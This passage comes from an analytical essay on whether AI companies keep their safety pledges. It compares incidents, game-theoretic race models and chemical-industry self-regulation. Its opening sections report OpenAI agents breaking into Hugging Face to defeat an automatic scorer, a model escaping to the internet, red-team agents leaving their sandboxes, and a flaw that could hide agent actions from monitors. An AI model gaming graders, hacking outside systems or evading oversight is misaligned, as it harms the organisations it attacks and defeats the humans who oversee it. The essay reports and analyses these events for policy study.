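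Another difficulty is that thresholds measure what a model can do, whereas the staff in May and June saw what the models actually did. OpenAI had no severity levels for misbehaviour that staff could use to decide when to stop a test, and it was still developing them on 26 August.

### Who could check OpenAI's account

On 24 July, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Fortune (2026) that "OpenAI should share far more details". She also wanted companies across the industry to be more open about how they use their own AI internally. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after announcing its role.

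METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, published their own investigation on the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days in total at OpenAI and read about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the models' written reasoning. They counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages on the message board, and found that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

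METR and Redwood also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the test answers, as journalists had usually written. The agents had already worked out how to produce an answer for any task, but they lacked a way to get the scorer to accept that they had earned it. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their reason to break in. OpenAI later found that its own version of the scorer never made the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

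The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, according to Redwood Research, and most of the records came from the last week of that period. This excluded both the May sighting and the later week in which OpenAI failed to notice the breach. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why managers missed the warnings. The investigators said that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

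A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of setting extremely restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access American air-crash investigators have, by law if necessary. According to The Decoder, METR itself says a full investigation would need much more than it got. Investigators would have to run the models themselves, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

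OpenAI's report has gaps too. It left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had published a more technical account four weeks earlier, so outsiders could at least compare its evidence with OpenAI's.

### What OpenAI paused in August

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let work resume project by project. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. This kind of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, but it had sometimes rewarded cheating, which may have taught the models some of what they did in July.

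OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) described the company as moving resources towards safety. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a company that spends $100 million running its models would spend about $20 million more to monitor them this way.

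OpenAI said it slowed down because of the breach and the warning about Astra. Its framework required it to secure the development of a "Critical" model but did not require it to halt training after an accident, and OpenAI said it now needed an approach that went beyond the framework. The August pause therefore partly fulfilled an existing commitment and was partly a choice the company made under pressure.

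### Breaches that others disclosed later

Other developers had similar accidents. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In a 31 August post, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

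The order of events suggests that OpenAI's admission prompted two other companies to search their records, or to publish what they had already found. Either response is a point in favor of disclosure. The sequence also suggests that without the Hugging Face affair, the public would have waited longer to hear about break-ins that had begun months earlier.

The slowest notice concerned a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The access happened in June, and the Australian government received the report on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. OpenAI notified Hugging Face nine days after agents broke in, but Hugging Face had already found the intruder itself. An organisation with weaker security might not have noticed, and would then have depended entirely on the developer to tell it.

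### The September escape and the months after it

On 20 September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, which gave the company a list of faults to repair. OpenAI did not find an easy way for agents to get online while hiding from its monitors. Training resumed on 1 October.

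OpenAI responded much faster this time than it had in the summer. According to California's lawsuit, it took about two hours to stop the run, whereas in June and July more than three weeks had passed between the first alert and the shutdown of the test. But in August OpenAI had told staff to pause within half an hour if they could not dismiss a serious alert. If California is right about the two hours, and if the escape counted as serious under that rule, OpenAI missed the deadline within weeks of setting it.

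OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not met safety standards in internal tests. No one outside the company had used the model or found a fault in it. This is the clearest case of a company cancelling a launch because of its own test results, although OpenAI was by then under official investigation and had strong reasons to avoid another accident. In November, it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a "High" rating for self-improvement.

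On 22 October METR and Redwood published the results of a trial review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this. The next day OpenAI announced that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

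The table compares the four ratings with the two escapes at OpenAI.

| Case | First to notice | What the written rule required | What the company did, and when | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Evaluators, before release | Stricter safeguards unless the model was clearly below the threshold | Applied them on release day, after early preparation | Readers of Anthropic's report on the safeguards |
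| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI, before release | No release at "High" until safeguards reduced the risk enough | Applied them at release, about a month after a general warning | Outside red-teamers |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI, before release | The same, plus disputed safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour | Applied the first kind at release and denied that it needed the second | Irregular, for hacking ability; Midas Project, from public documents |
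| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI, during development | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Paused some work at once; limited release after 27 days | Outside testers whom OpenAI chose |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | OpenAI staff in May; Hugging Face found the break-in | Disputed, because OpenAI did not rate the models "Critical" | Let the test continue in June; shut it down on 20 July; paused training afterwards | Hugging Face; METR and Redwood, for part of the period |
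| September escape, 2026 | OpenAI's monitors, within minutes | Since August, a pause within 30 minutes of a serious alert that staff could not dismiss | Stopped the run after about two hours, by California's account; paused for 11 days | California, through its lawsuit |

### Written rules and public exposure

In all four rating cases the company acted while it was still in doubt, as a good written rule should require. These are successes for the smoke alarm idea, though three of them demanded little of the companies. In those three, Anthropic and OpenAI had already prepared the safeguards and released the models on the day they announced the ratings, so outsiders learned of the danger and the response together and had no chance to object before the launch. Astra was the only case in which the public got the warning first and saw the company delay work it wanted to do.

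The companies responded worst to warnings that were not test scores. A model's result on a hacking test went to people whose job was to compare it with a threshold, but a message that one agent left for another during the same test went to engineers, who treated it as a software fault. A framework can work well for test scores and still be useless for other kinds of warning.

OpenAI's own alert led it to investigate on 19 July, and it began stopping tests before it knew of any link to Hugging Face, so it would be unfair to say that it acted on the breach only because it was caught. But it had little choice about going public. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, so OpenAI's role would probably have come out anyway. The long technical report and the outside investigation came after public demands for more detail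 and openness. The events of September and the cancelled release are better evidence of what OpenAI does without outside pressure, although being under investigation still put some pressure on it.

### Warnings that nobody reports

These cases are a poor sample because all of them became public. Suppose a company receives 40 serious warnings in a year, responds well to 10 and ignores 30. It announces the 10 good responses, because they help explain why its new products are safe. Outsiders discover 2 of the 30 failures. The public record will then show 12 warnings and 10 good responses, a success rate of 83%, when the true rate is 25%.

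The public record may also undercount the times companies heeded warnings. A company might stop a dangerous experiment early and tell nobody, since it would have no product to announce and no victim to inform. METR's praise for the incidents that OpenAI caught and shared with it in June suggests that this sometimes happens.

OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations give a rough idea of how much the public record leaves out. Most of the organisations have never been publicly named, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. Outsiders cannot tell how often OpenAI acted on a warning in time without a list of what happened and when the company first knew. Even a complete list would cover only the incidents OpenAI had detected, and METR and Redwood had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions off the list.

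## Whether pledges survive competition

A company that heeds a warning may lose customers to a rival that ignores one. Suppose two companies have each promised to delay every new model for three months of outside testing, and each now decides whether to keep its promise. The table shows what each company gains under each combination of choices, on an invented scale, with the first company's figure first.

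| | Second company keeps its promise | Second company drops it |
|---|---|---|
| First company keeps its promise | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First company drops it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first company gains 1 by dropping its promise, whatever the second does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the second keeps its promise, and 2 instead of 1 if the second doesn't. The second company faces the same choice, so both drop their promises and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Wildeford thinks AI companies are in one, and that they may need regulation to get out of it, just as labour laws stop employers from competing by treating workers worse.

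A penalty can reverse the result. If a company expects to lose f by dropping its promise, dropping it brings 4 − f, compared with 3 for keeping it, when the rival keeps its promise, and 2 − f, compared with 1, when the rival doesn't. Keeping the promise is therefore better in both cases if f is above 1. Like q·S in the earlier inequality, f depends on the chance of discovery, so a loss of 5 is enough if that chance is 30% (f = 1.5) but not if it is 10% (f = 0.5).

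Companies face this choice again with each new model, so they can punish each other for breaking promises. Suppose each company keeps its promise until the other breaks one, then never keeps it again. A company that cheats gains 1 immediately and then loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. If it values a gain in the next round at a fraction δ of the same gain now, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as much as the gain when δ is at least one half. Patient companies can therefore keep their word without a regulator. They need more patience if cheating is hard to see. When a rival takes one extra round to notice, δ has to be at least about 0.71. If a company expects the next model to settle the race for good, the threat of later losses won't deter it from cheating.

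This kind of punishment is harder to target when there are more companies. If one of six cheats, the other five can punish it only by dropping their own promises, which also hurts the companies that behaved well. A rival outside the agreement is even harder to deal with, because it has no promise to break. Against such a rival, a company that signs and keeps its promise gets 1, while one that stays out gets 2. Penalties that apply only to signatories don't help. With f at 1.5, a signatory that drops its promise gets only 0.5, so it does better to keep the promise and get 1, and a company that foresees this will not sign.

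### What models of AI races find

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled two developers racing for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Each developer works either safely or unsafely for the whole race. Safe work costs money, while unsafe work costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast in their main example. An unsafe developer risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has won.

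Whether safety is worth the delay depends on p, the chance of disaster. If both developers work unsafely, they progress 1.5 times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. They are better off taking the risk if 1.5 × (1 − p) is above 1, which means p is below about 33%. When p is above about 78%, developers choose safety without any agreement. Between those levels, both would do better if both worked safely, but unsafe work spreads because developers copy whoever is most successful.

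The researchers then let developers commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer that has committed can be penalized for working unsafely. Its rival or an outside institution imposes the penalty by slowing that developer down. With this option, unsafe work became less common in the middle range. Where the risk was low, developers that had not committed were still free to take it, which is the better outcome in the model.

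This is encouraging for pledges with penalties, but weak support for the pledges companies have made. In the main simulations, the penalty cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, and no signatory of the Seoul commitments faces a comparable penalty. Smaller penalties worked less well in the middle range, and when punishing a cheat harmed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers made the promise and broke it. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster would harm everyone, exempting developers that never made a pledge is much less attractive.

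Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 assume that the companies share the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximising firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of it. The chance of disaster tends to rise as the gap widens, and a disaster would end both firms' profits for good.

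If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research without government intervention because each fears for its own profits. In between, either outcome is stable because each firm will do what it expects the other to do. A pledge should be most useful in this middle range, where it could work without a penalty if it led each firm to expect restraint from the other. But restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide a new model's abilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. The leading companies do use models internally before outsiders know much about them.

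Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is much less hopeful. In its model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe would destroy what all three have at stake, and arriving early improves a company's chance of a commercial prize. Each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds. As a result, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if this cuts the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule that set one pace for everybody, a cut of 0.25 points would make the delay worthwhile. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

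In the model, companies start with a research share of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe at that level is 75%. The table shows what happens if they cut that share.

| Research share | Chance of catastrophe if one company cuts to this share | If all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

When one company holds back alone, it achieves 27% to 30% of what the same restraint achieves when every company joins in. The bottom row amounts to an almost complete halt to research and lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69, so the upper rows are closer to what companies might really promise. More rivals also make the race faster. Each company spends 11% of its computing power on this research when there are two companies, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four.

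The percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting risk of 25%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan also assumes that each company chooses one research share and keeps it, so no company can later punish another for cheating. This assumption removes the mechanism that sustains restraint in the repeated game, which partly explains why Gan is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh. Gan's pessimism is most convincing for a short race, in which companies would have little time to respond to each other.

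Gan's model also shows why promises about safeguards may achieve less than they appear to. If every company raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, partly because the companies would respond by racing harder. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4%.

Companies that are behind may be the first to break a pledge. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tended to choose unsafe development when they were behind. This finding came from exploratory analysis rather than a preregistered test, and the game was short and put only a player's own winnings at risk. But it fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, even when the leader is willing to pause. In a related game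 in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), AI models followed more extreme strategies than people did, which suggests caution about using them to play the companies in such experiments.

### Three promises that companies rewrote

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

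There is a reasonable case for such a clause, since withholding a dangerous capability protects fewer people once anyone can get it elsewhere. A threat to relax can also help sustain a pledge. In the repeated game, companies keep their promises because their rivals would otherwise drop theirs. In Han and colleagues' model, the developers who did best at enforcing commitments worked unsafely when the other side would not commit.

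The critics' answer is Wildeford's prisoner's dilemma, in which one company's carelessness gives the next a reason to be careless. OpenAI's threat to relax its safeguards deters a rival only if the rival would suffer as a result, and a small developer hoping to win customers with an unrestricted model may not care. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the rival's system is dangerous and whether its safeguards are comparable, so a mistaken judgement could lead OpenAI to relax first and give other companies a reason to follow.

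Google gave similar reasons when it removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford sees a wider pattern in which companies make bold ethical promises while the public is watching and quietly retreat when the market or their strategy changes. Still, Google's pledge lasted more than six years even though it didn't bind any rival. In the terms of the game, Google could only choose between payoffs of 1 and 2, never 3, and it seems to have accepted 1 until military work became more attractive.

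Anthropic's change matters most of the three for the smoke alarm idea because it concerned the promise to stop. The policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the company's unconditional promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave frontier development to companies with weaker protections.

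The obvious objection is that the new promise lapses in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. If the two leading developers both adopted Anthropic's condition and neither was far ahead, neither would have to pause.

Gan's figures suggest that Anthropic gave up something of value. In Gan's model, a company that slowed down alone still reduced the danger by 7 to 18 percentage points. However, the model's three companies are equally careful, so it leaves out Anthropic's main worry, which is who would take the lead. Gan also finds that rivals might respond to a little restraint by speeding up if the prize for winning were smaller relative to what each company would keep anyway. Anthropic therefore had a reason to make its promise depend on what others do, but it would have been better to make the pause depend on whether rivals also agreed to stop. That would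 have given rivals a reason to agree, and a company can easily conclude that its lead is too small to justify a pause.

### Calls to slow down together

Rivals have sometimes cooperated on safety. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both relaxed some of their outer safeguards for the tests, and Anthropic reported worrying behaviour in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The tests were useful, but they required little sacrifice because the models were already public and neither company had to delay anything.

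On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at its launch, including Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

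The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI supported the idea, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. None of these statements committed a company to a delay, so they are better evidence of shared concern than of willingness to make sacrifices.

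Amodei asked for more in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. He proposed three steps:

1. every frontier company would give embedded evaluators the access an employee has;
2. companies in democratic countries would agree limits on the pace of progress;
3. governments would seek coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

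Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk said only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman had endorsed the whole plan.

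The two governments whose help Amodei needed were unenthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. China is the rival outside the agreement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a formal model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader pauses while a laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe a catastrophe would harm it more, but having fewer chips is not enough by itself to make it stop. If that is right, sharing evidence of accidents with Chinese developers may do more for a joint slowdown than tighter export controls, which Amodei also wants.

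Embedded evaluators are the natural first step because companies cannot keep to a speed limit if nobody can measure their speed. The same article points out that the test-ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. An evaluator inside can tell the difference, so a company that cheats can hide it for less time, and companies need less patience to sustain cooperation in the repeated game.

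### What the companies have delivered

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard, but Anthropic has also promised to give access to METR, which has no such partnership with Anthropic.

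On 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

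That last gap matters most for a pledge, because outsiders are no better able to tell whether OpenAI has kept it. Apollo will still publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. But Apollo is not allowed to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

In October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Zvi reports that all three later described the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their description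 where access is concerned. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator, and did not mention Altman's promise.

The companies have done less about speed. Gan points out that the Accord sets no limit on it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a 30 November post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI had also paused training, after its own accidents. Both companies therefore accepted some delay without a law or a joint agreement, which is more than the one-round game predicts. But a company that stops to repair its security may be protecting itself as much as everyone else.

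### Whether competition law allows a joint slowdown

Miller reported that Amodei, in his September essay, asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. He had good reason to ask, because American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and an agreement to develop better models more slowly could look like such a restriction. The agreement may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although the association argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings.

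Agreements about tests and standards carry less antitrust risk. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that officials judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against any harm to competition. Shared test methods and incident reports fit this approach much better than a cap on research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that companies cooperate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. But Gan notes that the Accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Lawyers still treated safety pacts as a legal risk in November, when Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) offered advice on managing it in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

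Some critics think the law is right to be suspicious. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) accuses Amodei of trying to raise his rivals' costs, since a constraint that Anthropic accepts alone becomes an advantage once governments impose it on everyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also argues that pacing would protect established companies from newcomers. In the game, though, an honest company and a cynical one would both ask for a rule that bound their rivals, because either gets a payoff of only 1 by keeping a costly promise alone. A company's behavior before such a rule exists is better evidence of its motives than its request for one. By that standard, Anthropic's 2026 record is mixed. In February it loosened its promise to pause, but in the autumn it delayed a model.

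A waiver would let the companies negotiate, but they would still be tempted to cheat. If all of them slowed down equally, their positions in the race would stay the same, and a company that secretly sped up would still improve its chance of winning.

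## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

A convincing study of the AI pledges would need years of results and similar companies that never signed to compare them with. Some older industries have both, and the best evidence comes from the American chemical industry, where fewer than 200 companies belonged to a voluntary safety programme in the 1990s and more than a thousand stayed out.

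### Comparing companies that joined with companies that did not

Just as a programme can look more effective than it is when careful companies join, it can look less effective than it is when companies with poor records join to improve their image. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this kind of adverse selection as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation. The others are members that shirk after joining and companies that benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

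Researchers have several ways to correct for selection. They can match each member with a non-member of similar size, products and record, but this cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as how much the managers care about safety. They can also compare each company with itself before and after it joined. This removes any lasting difference between companies, but it relies on the companies that joined or left during the study, and there may be only a few.

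Researchers can avoid both problems by using an instrumental variable, which is something that leads some companies to join but has no other effect on the outcome. Suppose a tax rule makes membership cheaper for 100 companies but not for 100 similar ones. In the first group, 60 join and emissions fall by 11% on average, while in the second, 20 join and emissions fall by 9%. The extra 40 members make up 40% of the first group and account for the difference of 2 percentage points, so joining cut their emissions by about 5 points on average (2 ÷ 0.4). This estimate is valid only if the tax rule did not affect emissions in any other way.

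### How Responsible Care worked

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry because, according to polls, most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989, and made participation a condition of membership.

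Members accepted ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to preparing for emergencies. The codes specified procedures but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. AI companies have similar freedom under the Seoul commitments, since each company sets its own thresholds.

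Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested members' openness by telephoning 192 member plants with nine questions about safety and environmental policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that when the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information. By then the association had added reviews by other chemical companies, but these did not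 check whether a plant was breaking the law.

### Emissions

King and Lenox published the first large test in 2000, a study of 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories must by law report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business.

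Responsible Care members were larger, better known and dirtier than other companies, even after allowing for what they made. They also improved more slowly relative to the rest of their sector, although the difference was only about a ninth of the normal variation in a company's annual progress. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

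The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during the study. But after 1990 the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 points among members. Without this comparison, the programme would have looked very successful. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

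King and Lenox mention a more favourable explanation. The programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had not joined and so pushed them to improve. If it did, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefit. A study of AI pledges would face the same problem if customers began to expect every developer to follow the pledges.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger made a more serious attempt to deal with selection in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), which followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Some of their instrumental variables came from other plants with the same owner. They explain the idea in an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that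 pressure should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline. The size of the increase is uncertain. In the draft, which used a smaller sample and looked at air pollution per employee, members appeared about 20% worse before the correction for selection. After the correction, they were only about 3% to 5% worse, which could have been due to chance. Even on the most favourable reading of the draft's main estimate, membership cut pollution by no more than 2%.

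The method's weak point is that pressure on one plant may also affect a company's other plants. For example, a company that develops a cleaner process in New Jersey may well use it in Louisiana too. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's statistical checks did not reveal a problem, although such checks cannot rule one out. Still, King and Lenox used a different method and also found no benefit, so the case that the early programme failed to cut emissions is fairly strong.

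### Accidents

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission recommended that the oil industry adopt a programme modelled on Responsible Care. Nobody had yet tested whether Responsible Care prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) did so in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, using records from 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They counted accidents that killed someone or sent at least three people to hospital.

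Companies with more dangerous plants were more likely to join Responsible Care, which biases a raw comparison of accident rates against the programme. Slides presenting Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* give 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants. To correct for the bias, the researchers used the share of a company's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. The law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so a company with a higher share could meet Responsible Care's pollution promises at less extra cost. The equipment that removes the pollutants does little to prevent falls or explosions, so the share should have little direct effect on accidents.

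With this correction, membership prevented an estimated 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. With matching instead, the estimate is only 0.66. The larger figure is somewhat suspect because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level and the same method gives an impossible result elsewhere. It implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds for every 100 plants but 6.70 of the kinds most closely related to the codes, even though the first number should include the second. The study provides reasonable evidence that the programme prevented accidents, but not a reliable estimate of how many.

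The benefit may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010, they found no significant reduction. Perhaps the programme helped only early on, or other companies caught up.

### Why safety improved when emissions did not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the difference comes from how much each promise cost a company to keep and how much the company gained by keeping it. Better management can prevent many accidents at little expense. Responsible Care gave chief executives a reason to pay attention to safety, because they had to sign reports on it and face their peers at quarterly regional meetings. Workers also wanted safer plants, and fewer accidents meant lower insurance and legal costs. Cutting pollution, however, often required expensive new equipment, and because the law did not limit many of the chemicals, a company might gain nothing by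 emitting less of them.

In the earlier inequality, D was low and h was high for accidents, while the reverse was true for much of the pollution. The programme seems to have worked where it reminded companies to do what was already in their interest. Likewise, AI companies may keep promises to secure their model weights more readily than promises to delay a profitable release, because theft would hurt the companies too.

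Part of the difference may come from measurement. Companies estimate and report their own emissions, whereas a death or several hospital admissions is harder to overlook. King and Lenox suggest that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. But if members had always been more careful, comparing each company with its own past would largely have removed this bias, and that comparison did not show a benefit either.

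### What outside certification changed

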